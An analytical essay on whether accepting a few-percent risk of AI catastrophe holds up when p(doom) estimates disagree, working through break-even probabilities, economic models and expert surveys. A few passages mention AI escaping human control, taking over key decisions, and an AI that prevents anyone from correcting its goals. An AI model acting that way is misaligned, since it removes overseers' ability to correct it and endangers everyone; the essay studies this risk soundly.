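# Whether accepting a few percent risk of AI catastrophe holds up when the estimates disagree

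## What is being accepted, and what it means for the verdict to hold up

Advanced AI may bring cures, scientific discoveries and wealth, but many of the people who build it think it could kill everyone. Some who take both possibilities seriously reach an *acceptance verdict*, the conclusion that the benefits of developing advanced AI justify a stated risk of catastrophe, typically a few percent. The verdict depends on an estimate of that risk, and published estimates range from under 1 percent to above 50 percent. Accepting a 3 percent risk doesn't mean accepting a 30 percent one, so whether the verdict holds up may depend on which estimate is used.

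The disagreement reached a wide public in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He replied that Coxon was right and said of human extinction, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and many people took Hubinger's reply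 for either a communications blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

Hubinger gave the 10 percent figure as a personal view, and Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* pointed out that Anthropic had not adopted it. He also called the risk from existing models low, so his figure concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Some details changed as others repeated the claim. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, turned "the next decade" into "by 2030", which more than doubles the yearly risk. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* credited the figure to Coxon. These slips are small, but anyone who calls a 10 percent risk acceptable has to specify the outcome and the date.

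### What kind of number p(doom) is

People in the field call such a figure *p(doom)*, meaning a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. L'Express traces the expression to a Boston programmer in 2009 and its popularity to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction. People use the term loosely. Shendruk counts only extinction, while Samuel Marks, a second Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes".

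Inside a lab, Axios suggested, a 10 percent p(doom) "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", whereas almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That interpretation is the reporters', not Hubinger's, but the estimates do differ in kind. The risk of a plane crash is calculated from the number of flights flown and lost, and AI has no equivalent record. As Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one. The political scientist who writes as hegemon, in *We're all going to die?*, applies the older distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, the distribution of outcomes is known, whereas under uncertainty there are no past cases from which to build one, so a percentage expresses how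 confident somebody is.

No one can check the forecast in the usual way either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, and then waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls this method "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI systems also forecast smaller AI disasters, down to the loss of a thousand lives. People can observe losses of that size, which may provide some evidence about larger ones.

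*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not base policy on these estimates, because they come from no validated model or method and a government that acts on a probability owes the public an explanation of it. The best reply, from the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, is that markets rely on similar guesses all the time. A company cannot go bankrupt often enough to yield a frequency, yet investors factor their guesses about its bankruptcy into its share price, and other people act on that price. One reader answered that traders lose money when they guess badly, while AI researchers mostly do not.

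The reader has reason to trust p(doom) less than a share price, but the critics' objection does not favor caution or boldness. A 2 percent estimate used to argue for going ahead is no better founded than a 10 percent estimate used to argue for stopping. Declining to name a probability does not avoid the choice either, since going ahead makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is low enough. Because the numbers are weak, a verdict should not rest on one of them without a check on whether it holds under the others.

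### Expected value

The usual way to combine a probability with what is at stake is *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) notes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. This figure is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, and not the number of people who would be saved in any one of them.

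An example with invented values shows how the acceptance verdict depends on the probability of catastrophe. Let refusing to develop advanced AI be worth 0, developing it successfully +1, and catastrophe −9. If the probability of catastrophe is 2 percent, developing AI has an expected value of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−9) = 0.8, which is better than refusing. At 25 percent it is 0.75 − 2.25 = −1.5, which is worse. The two options have equal expected value at 10 percent, which is called the *break-even probability*. Nobody has measured whether catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good, and many people would say it is far worse than that.

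### The verdict at its strongest

The version of the verdict worth testing compares a future with advanced AI to one without it, and neither is safe. If humanity refuses advanced AI, people will keep dying of diseases it might have helped to cure, and the other threats to civilization will remain unchanged. A verdict that rests only on a large potential benefit and a small risk is easy to refute.

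In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws on the history of nuclear power. The activists who fought it in the 1970s and 1980s were certain that they were protecting the world from meltdowns and weapons, but in his telling they brought about a heavier reliance on fossil fuels, and with it the climate crisis. A few weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he added that even before AI he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century well above 2 percent, from nuclear war, climate change or the collapse of ecosystems. The forecasts that Harford reports point the same way, though AI systems made them and they may not be reliable. They put the chance of a catastrophe that kills roughly a billion people by 2050 at 8.5 percent from all causes and at under 5 percent from AI. That leaves at least 3.5 percent for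 dangers that would remain if nobody built advanced AI.

So the 0 in the example stands for the world without advanced AI, including all its deaths and dangers, and the +1 is the improvement on that world. This answers much of the comparison with planes and reactors, because a passenger who distrusts an aircraft can stay at home and lose little, while going without advanced AI leaves those deaths and dangers in place.

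The argument has two weaknesses. First, people can later take up a technology they refused, as they can with reactors, while extinction leaves nobody to change course. Aaronson himself allows that the nuclear story may have another twist. Second, the benefits are less certain than the word "success" implies. A reader commenting on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argued that an AI able to cure all diseases would also be much more likely to be capable of killing people, and that much of the probability of survival lies in futures where AI never becomes superhuman and little changes. At a 5 percent risk, the example gives an expected value of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. If half of the surviving futures turn out no better than refusing, the value falls to 0.475 − 0.45 = 0.025, which leaves almost no case for going ahead.

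The verdict also depends on who is refusing the risk. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports Coxon's claim that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". This is Coxon's account, not the company's, but the reasoning is familiar and leads to a different verdict. If a company expects its rivals to carry on, stopping would leave most of the risk in place, so it is not choosing between AI and no AI. Accepting the risk could therefore hold up as a verdict for the company but fail for humanity as a whole, which could in principle make everyone stop. The values 0, +1 and −9 apply to humanity's choice.

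### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Aaronson's February post also makes an early attempt to say how much risk would be too much. He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as "the maximum probability they'd accept of an existential catastrophe" in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, where answers exist. He confesses that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

The definition is tentatively worded and narrow. It weighs the risk against knowledge, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or the true quantum theory of gravity, and doesn't mention cures or lives saved. It is the most risk Aaronson would accept, not his estimate of the risk, though some readers took it for one. In the March post he corrected them, then estimated a probability of around 2 percent that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or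 higher probability that it plays one in saving humanity. On balance he favored proceeding "with extreme caution".

A limit of about 2 percent and an estimate of about 2 percent leave no margin. But Aaronson could reasonably accept a higher risk in his March judgment than in the Faust bargain, because the March judgment includes the possible rescue of humanity, a larger benefit. The limit and the estimate therefore have to concern the same bargain before anyone compares them. The second reader to comment on the February post disputed only Aaronson's estimate. He thought nobody could reasonably put the probability of doom below about 30 percent, in which case Aaronson's 2 percent limit forbids going ahead and the verdict is reversed. Aaronson based his limit on his own feelings. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have since built models that derive such limits from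 explicit assumptions.

### Four possible results

An estimate is open if the evidence does not rule it out. Checking an acceptance verdict against all the open estimates has four possible results. The table uses invented ranges and the values from the example, which put break-even at 10 percent.

| Result for the verdict | Open estimates of catastrophe | Expected value of developing AI |
|---|---|---|
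| Holds for every open estimate | 1 to 6 percent | +0.9 to +0.4 |
| Fails for every open estimate | 15 to 40 percent | −0.5 to −3 |
| Depends on the estimate | 1 to 25 percent | +0.9 to −1.5 |
| Cannot be assessed | No defensible range, or no stated event, period or values | None |

Real disagreement can look much like the third row. In a survey of researchers that Hanania cites, the quartiles for the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment were 1, 10 and 25 percent. In the example, 1 percent means going ahead, 10 percent means indifference and 25 percent means refusing.

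A *robust verdict* stays the same for every estimate and every set of values that the evidence leaves open. If catastrophe is worth −99 instead of −9, break-even drops from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the verdict in the first row of the table no longer holds. Another of Hanania's readers claimed that the case for caution is robust, because chances of 2 percent and 17 percent call for very similar policies, namely cutting the risk by a few orders of magnitude. In the example, 2 percent is below break-even and 17 percent is above it. Both count against going ahead only if catastrophe is worse than −49. The reader may well believe that it is, but the argument then depends on that value, which needs its own defense.

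If the verdict depends on the estimate, better evidence about the probability could settle it, and it is clear which estimates are in dispute. But if nobody can defend any range of estimates, nobody can assess the verdict, and the numbers support neither accepting the risk nor refusing it. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, seems to take a position between these two. Harford quotes him as calling a p(doom) of 10 percent "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

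The limit should come before the probability, because a person who already has a favorite probability can pick a limit to suit it. A risk researcher, commenting on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, also puts decision thresholds first, arguing that p(doom) matters only in relation to specific decisions. The test therefore begins by stating the verdict as a break-even probability. The next steps are to find out what the published estimates measure, and then either average them or reason from the whole range. The last steps are to check whether someone chose the number because it was convenient, and to ask whether anyone can demonstrate an upper bound on the risk and whether acceptance should wait until they do.

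## Turning the verdict into a break-even probability

Anyone who accepts a 3 percent risk of catastrophe has a maximum risk they would accept, even if they have never worked it out. That maximum follows from how much they think would be gained from success and lost in a catastrophe.

Take refusing as the baseline, worth 0. Let G be the gain from success and L the loss from catastrophe, both measured against refusing and both written as positive numbers. If p is the probability of catastrophe, developing AI has an expected value of (1 − p)G − pL. This equals the value of refusing when (1 − p)G = pL, which gives

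p = G / (G + L)

In the example of 0, +1 and −9, G is 1 and L is 9, so the break-even probability, or *threshold*, is 10 percent.

The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of G to L, so we need to estimate how many successes would make up for one catastrophe, but not how good a cure for cancer is in absolute terms. A threshold of 10 percent implies nine successes per catastrophe, and Aaronson's limit of 2 percent implies 49. In the 10 percent case, we can set G to 1 and L to 9. If half of the surviving futures are no better than refusing, the average gain falls to 0.5 and the threshold to 0.5/9.5, or 5.3 percent.

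The same equation can also give the benefit needed to justify a given risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players racing to build AI and calculates this benefit for a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who weighs everyone's welfare. In the example, a 10 percent risk requires a gain of 1 and a 25 percent risk requires a gain of 3. The planner counts the catastrophe twice because both players would suffer it. A player who counted only its own loss would accept the same risk for a smaller benefit.

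Economists often assign the value 0 to death rather than to refusal. Adding 9 to every number in the example makes catastrophe 0, refusing 9 and success 10, and the threshold is still 10 percent (1 − 9/10). In general, the threshold is 1 − (value of refusing / value of success). On this scale, success in the example makes the future only about 11 percent better than it would be without advanced AI. People who expect a much larger improvement will get a much higher threshold.

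### When the benefit is longer life

The highest thresholds come from counting years of life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares how many more years people alive today would live on average if superintelligence were launched immediately or never. Without superintelligence, he assumes they would live another 40 years, roughly the gap between world life expectancy and the median age. If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07 percent a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years (1 divided by 0.0007).

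If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent. A success gains 1,360 years and a catastrophe loses 40, so one success would make up for 34 catastrophes, whereas in the running example it takes nine successes to make up for one catastrophe.

Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit, in which life expectancy rises from 40 years to only 60. The threshold is then 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. It would fall to 10 percent if successful AI added only about four and a half years to the average person's life.

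His general formula allows for life getting better as well as longer. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after, launching is worthwhile when x is below 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀). Doubling the quality of life in the 60-year case raises the threshold from 33 to 67 percent.

On its stated assumptions, the simple model shows that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97 percent. Bostrom has said that it is not meant to show that a risk that high is "acceptable". In his paper, he also considers models in which a launch can wait while safety improves, and he warns that the discussion "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations".

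The simple model values every extra year equally, but its high thresholds do not depend on that assumption. The assumption calls for caution because it makes a coin flip between doubling your remaining life and dying at once exactly break-even, and Bostrom himself says few people would take that bet. He later lets additional years count for less, using a rate of decline from health economics. Applying that rate to the simple model lowers the thresholds modestly, from 97 percent to about 93 and from 33 percent to about 26.

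The thresholds depend far more on whose years count. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, although many of them care about future generations. Suppose that humanity would otherwise survive at its present size for another 140 years beyond the 40 in the model, and that AI would not benefit the people born in that time. A catastrophe then destroys 180 years of life per living person instead of 40. In the 60-year case, the threshold drops from 33 to 10 percent. In the 1,400-year case, the threshold is still 88 percent, and would fall to 10 percent only if about 12,200 years of future human life were counted, which is only a few times the length of recorded history.

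Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he expects that the average person would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. If he is right about people's preferences, different values of G and L can represent them, but not the requirement that people agree first.

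### When the benefit is wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) begins with a different benefit, faster economic growth. He imagines an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in each year of use, and asks how many years people should run it. He says he made up the risk figures.

To compare growth with death, he needs a price for a year of life. American estimates are around $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. At today's living standards, one more year of AI brings a gain of 10 percent of consumption and an expected loss of 6 percent, which is the 1 percent risk times 6. The higher consumption and the loss of life would both last for the whole future, so the length of the future cancels out. The gain is larger than the loss, so people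 should run the AI.

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss from a 1 percent yearly risk then equals the 10 percent gain from growth. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under *log utility*, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people are. They should then stop once consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1 percent yearly risk is about 67 percent, so the total risk is about 33 percent.

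If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the first year brings an expected loss of 12 percent against a gain of 10 percent, so people should never switch the AI on. Later years don't change this, because life only becomes more valuable as people get richer. The break-even yearly risk is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent. Raising the risk from 1 to 2 percent crosses that point and cuts the best length of use from 40 years to none. Jones considers both figures within the range of reasonable uncertainty, so his model's verdict is not robust under log utility.

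The 33 percent is the total risk that people have run by the time another year of AI stops being worthwhile, not a break-even probability. In Jones's units, well-being is 6 today and 10 after the 55-fold increase, so a single gamble on that increase would break even at 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent. Some totals below 33 percent are also unacceptable in the model, such as the 18 percent that accumulates over ten years of AI at a 2 percent yearly risk. Someone with a p(doom) of 20 percent therefore cannot conclude from Jones's 33 percent that the risk is worth taking.

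Log utility is also an unusually bold assumption. The coefficient of *risk aversion* measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, and it is 1 for log utility. At 2 or 3, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume. With a coefficient of 2, well-being in Jones's model is 6 today and can never exceed 7. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, people should then run the AI for only 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent. With a coefficient of 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 percent.

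The second model in the same paper does produce break-even probabilities. In this model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. If they survive, consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2. The thresholds are 35 percent for utility very close to log, 4.9 percent for a risk aversion of 2 and 1.9 percent for a risk aversion of 3. These numbers are easy to confuse with 33, 4 and 2. In his slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) himself presents 33 percent as the answer to a question about a one-time risk, and gives "2% or less" for a risk aversion of 2 or 3. But the figures to compare with a one-time risk are the paper's 35, 4.9 and 1.9 percent.

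Even infinite wealth adds little to well-being once well-being has a ceiling. With a risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption would raise well-being from 6 to 7, so the break-even probability is 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent. Jones gets 7.1 percent because ordinary growth would eventually bring half of that gain without AI.

Longer life raises the thresholds much more than faster growth does. If AI also halves the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the thresholds for 10 percent growth rise from 4.9 to 29 percent and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. Dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are the same kind of loss, so a lower risk of one can directly offset a higher risk of the other. For a risk-averse society, the case for accepting more than a few percent risk therefore comes almost entirely from medicine rather than growth.

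This result also complicates Häggström's first objection. When Jones gives the future more weight, the threshold for infinite wealth with a risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, as the objection would suggest. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the threshold from 30 to 91 percent, because every future generation would live longer too. This increase assumes that the death rate would never halve without advanced AI. If ordinary medicine could halve it within a century or two, most of those future generations would live longer anyway, and the argument would be much weaker.

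### Thresholds below 1 percent

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, revised April 2026) gives the lowest thresholds. It models AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the most important decisions. In the model, consumption grows by as much as 30 percent a year if the AI's goals fit human flourishing, and everyone dies immediately if they don't. Without a takeover, growth continues at 1.75 percent.

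With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, meaning that a benefit counts 3 percent less for each year of delay, the paper finds that people should tolerate at most a 0.28 percent risk of immediate misalignment. One passage mistakenly gives this limit as 0.0028 percent, but the calculated probability is 0.0028, or 0.28 percent.

The threshold is so low partly because the model assumes that people today are already close to the maximum possible well-being. With a risk aversion of 1.5, well-being again has a ceiling, and the published thresholds imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. People would then already have 99.5 percent of the well-being that any amount of wealth could give them, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value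 and keeping everything else the same raises the threshold from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

Anyone who cites the 0.28 percent therefore also has to defend an extremely high value of life relative to consumption, though this does not make 16 percent the right answer. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI extends lives, which did most to raise the thresholds in Jones's model. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that AI might lower other risks of death but might also raise them, for example by designing deadly pathogens.

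Other values of risk aversion lead to extreme results. With risk aversion of 2, people should tolerate a risk of only about 0.001 percent, or 1 in 87,000. At 1, they should tolerate up to 45 percent. At 0.7, they should accept any risk short of certain extinction, because success has infinite value in the model, so any chance of it outweighs everything else.

The tolerable risk also depends on when the catastrophe would happen. An AI might begin with good goals but prevent anyone from correcting them later, leading to extinction after 50 years. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and almost no immediate risk, people should tolerate a 1.2 percent chance of this, about four times the threshold for immediate extinction. If the danger instead keeps growing as people get richer, they should never develop the AI.

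All of these figures rest on estimates of how individuals feel about risks to their own consumption. Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows whether the same numbers describe how humanity should feel about extinction. Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, because extinction would leave nobody to rebuild. If they are right, the thresholds in both papers should be lower.

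### Comparing two ranges

The break-even probability is the highest risk of catastrophe worth taking, so calculating it doesn't require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Even so, the answers in these papers range from about 0.001 to 97 percent. The table shows what they imply for a one-time risk of 3 percent, a typical figure in verdicts that the risk is acceptable.

| Model | Main assumption | Threshold | Accept a 3 percent risk? |
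|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | 97% | Yes |
| Bostrom | Life expectancy rises from 40 to 60 years | 33% | Yes |
| Jones | Growth only, risk aversion close to 1 | 35% | Yes |
| Jones | Growth only, risk aversion 2 | 4.9% | Yes |
| Jones | Growth only, risk aversion 3 | 1.9% | No |
| Jones | Growth and half the death rate, risk aversion 3 | 26.5% | Yes |
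| Growiec and Prettner | Growth only, risk aversion 1 | 45% | Yes |
| Growiec and Prettner | Growth only, risk aversion 1.5 | 0.28% | No |
| Growiec and Prettner | Growth only, risk aversion 2 | 0.001% | No |

The table shows that a person can be certain the risk is 3 percent and still not know whether to accept it. The threshold is a range too, because people can reasonably disagree about the values that go into it. The number of rows on each side means nothing, since anybody could add more by changing the assumptions.

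Acceptance is therefore robust only if the highest open estimate of the risk lies below the lowest open threshold. Suppose the gain from success could be from 0.5 to 1 and the loss from catastrophe from 9 to 19. The smallest gain and the largest loss give the lowest threshold, 0.5/19.5, or 2.6 percent. The highest is still 10 percent. Acceptance is then robust if the open estimates run from 1 to 2 percent, but not if they run from 1 to 3 percent, even though all of those estimates are far below 10 percent. Refusal is robust only if the lowest open estimate lies above the highest open threshold, which here is 10 percent.

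Almost no risk estimate gives the same verdict under every threshold in the table. The estimate would have to be below 0.001 percent to support accepting the risk under all of them, or above 97 percent to support refusing it. The next step is therefore to rule out some thresholds, for reasons unrelated to the verdicts they support. Jones dislikes log utility because it would justify any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. Growiec and Prettner also prefer a risk aversion above 1, because most estimates from people's actual choices are in that range. On the other side, there is good reason to doubt the 0.28 percent threshold, where a year of life is worth 430 years of consumption.

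Even with both extremes ruled out, a 3 percent risk exceeds Jones's threshold of 1.9 percent, which assumes a common degree of risk aversion and a conventional value of life. To justify accepting that risk, someone has to argue that AI would also lengthen lives considerably, or that people are less averse to risk than the model assumes.

### When benefit and risk rise together

The gain from success and the probability of catastrophe probably rise together, although the calculations so far have treated them as separate numbers. Hanania's reader argued this about an AI able to cure all diseases, and Jones makes the same point at the start of his paper. This correlation can reverse a verdict even when the average gain and the average risk are both correct.

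Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak or powerful. Weak AI has a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and a gain of 0.2 if it succeeds. Powerful AI has an 18 percent risk and a gain of 1.8. Catastrophe is worth −9 in both cases. The average risk is 9.5 percent and the average gain is 1. Someone who uses only these averages finds that the risk is just below the 10 percent threshold and goes ahead, expecting a value of 0.905 − 0.855 = +0.05.

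The correct method is to work out each case first:

| Case | Risk | Gain from success | Threshold | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 1% | 0.2 | 2.2% | +0.108 |
| Powerful AI | 18% | 1.8 | 16.7% | −0.144 |
| Average of the two expected values | | | | −0.018 |

Going ahead is now worse than refusing. The averages did not show that the large gain comes with the large risk, so catastrophe is most likely in the case where success would be worth most. If people could develop weak AI and stop there, they would have good reason to, but that is a different choice from accepting whatever kind of AI turns up.

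The same link can make the condition for robust acceptance too strict. If the risk from powerful AI were 15 percent and the rest were unchanged, going ahead now would beat refusing in both cases. Weak AI's 1 percent risk is below its 2.2 percent threshold, and powerful AI's 15 percent risk is below its 16.7 percent threshold. The condition would still fail, because the highest risk, 15 percent, is above the lowest threshold, 2.2 percent. That comparison combines the danger of powerful AI with the benefits of weak AI, and no actual AI has both. The condition applies as stated only if every open estimate could go with every open threshold. Otherwise, each estimate has to be compared with the threshold for the same kind of AI.

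Jones's reversal also depends on raising the risk without raising growth. Doubling the yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent ends the use of AI if growth stays at 10 percent. If the more dangerous AI also doubled growth to 20 percent, people with log utility should run it for 20 years, with the same 55-fold increase in consumption and the same 33 percent total risk as in the original case of 1 percent risk and 10 percent growth.

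Growiec and Prettner's model ties the benefit to the risk even more tightly. They argue that explosive growth requires AI to take over the main decisions, since slow human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back, and that this takeover exposes humanity to extinction. The overall p(doom) can therefore be low even when the risk is high in the only case that brings the large benefit. To illustrate a p(doom) of 0.38 percent, they suppose a 20 percent chance that transformative AI arrives, a 10 percent chance that it then takes over, and a 19 percent chance that the takeover ends in disaster, immediately or later. Someone deciding whether to allow the takeover has to compare the threshold with the 19 percent. The 0.38 percent is low mainly because most of the futures it covers have no takeover, and therefore no explosive growth.

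## Finding out what the estimates measure

The experts who put the risk from AI at 10 percent, a figure many people heard in September 2026, were answering different questions. Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In a large survey, the median AI researcher gave 10 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. On a forecasting panel, the median expert estimated that if AI progresses rapidly, there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Hinton's estimate is by far the most alarming because it covers the worst event and the shortest period.

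We need to know which event an estimate covers, by what date, under what conditions and from what causes before we compare it with a break-even probability.

### Making estimates comparable

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) mentions wider meanings of "doom", which can include permanent disempowerment, where people survive but no longer control their future, and mass death from which humanity recovers. The loss in the calculation has to match the event. In the running example, catastrophe is worth −9. If catastrophe here means extinction, and the loss is proportional to the number of deaths, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is worth −0.9. Its break-even probability is 1/1.9, or 53 percent, instead of 10 percent.

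Converting an estimate to a different deadline requires an assumption about when the danger occurs. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a range from Hubinger whose low end is a 10 percent risk within ten years. If the danger continued at the same yearly rate until 2100, the total risk would be about 54 percent, but if all of it came from the few years in which people first build superintelligence, the total would stay at about 10 percent.

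Like Growiec and Prettner's 0.38 percent, many estimates also include futures in which nobody builds advanced AI. The overall risk is the average of the risk if such AI arrives and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by the chance of each. Suppose someone estimates a 5 percent risk of catastrophe by 2100 and a 50 percent chance that advanced AI arrives by then. If all the risk comes through its arrival, the risk given arrival is 5/50, or 10 percent. In the example, developing AI is worth +0.5 at a 5 percent risk and 0 at a 10 percent risk. The decision whether to accept the risk should use the 10 percent, because it concerns what happens if people develop advanced AI.

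If AI would pose a 1 percent risk even without this arrival, the risk given arrival drops to 9 percent. The risk by 2100 may also be well below the eventual risk, because AI that arrives in 2095 has only five years to cause a catastrophe that counts.

The answer also depends on what counts as arrival. In the same survey of AI researchers, the typical respondent gave a 50 percent chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. The chance of arrival by 2100 is about 50 percent under the second definition, as in the example. It must be higher under the first, and if it is 80 percent, the same 5 percent estimate implies a risk of only 6.25 percent given arrival.

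Estimates usually include a guess about policy too. A reader used asteroids to explain why this is a problem, in a comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology. If we would certainly deflect any large asteroid, the chance of one wiping us out is about zero, but that is no reason to stop preparing to deflect them. Similarly, suppose the risk from AI is 3 percent with regulation and 12 percent without it, and a forecaster is 90 percent sure that governments will regulate. The forecaster's overall estimate is 3.9 percent. A government that decided not to regulate because this number is low would then face a 12 percent risk, which is above break-even.

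The reader thought the problem was worse for AI than for asteroids or climate change, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. There is no clear baseline in which people develop AI but do nothing about safety. Forecasters can still specify the laws and precautions their estimates assume, though few do.

The cause of a catastrophe matters because refusing advanced AI removes only some dangers. An estimate may include only catastrophes in which AI escapes human control, or it may also include attacks by people who use AI to design a virus. If those people could have made the virus without advanced AI, refusing the technology would not have prevented the attack.

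### What the surveys found

One of the largest surveys of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned them since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest round, from December 2024. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10 percent replied. It published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

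The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). It had no deadline, and respondents were not told to assume that advanced AI arrives. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. About half of these researchers are therefore at or above break-even in the running example, even before anyone converts their answers into a risk that assumes advanced AI arrives.

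The low response rate makes it hard to know how well these answers represent the field. Worried researchers may have been more willing to reply, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The answers were also 21 months old when published. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, since someone can put the risk of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about a problem that is already happening.

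Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey's question and again got 10 percent. As Kauk warns, the models are probably repeating published polls from their training data, so the matching result is not independent evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a more precise question in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years, and counts only catastrophes that AI causes directly. The panel gave separate answers for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by then.

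| Deadline | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid scenario is the relevant one for deciding whether to accept the risk, because most of the promised benefits depend on AI that powerful. If refusing means stopping at capable assistants, humanity would still face the 2 percent risk in the slow scenario. The value of 0 for refusing already includes that risk, so break-even should be compared with the full 10 percent risk in the rapid scenario, not the 8-point difference. The panel's answers also depend on what policies the forecasters expected. Some thought early disasters would lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

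In the Institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, the estimates depended heavily on which event was being forecast. AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars) spent months trying to persuade each other. The median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among the experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. For the death of more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12 percent and about 2 percent. In both groups, the median for extinction was about a quarter to a sixth of the median for the broader catastrophe.

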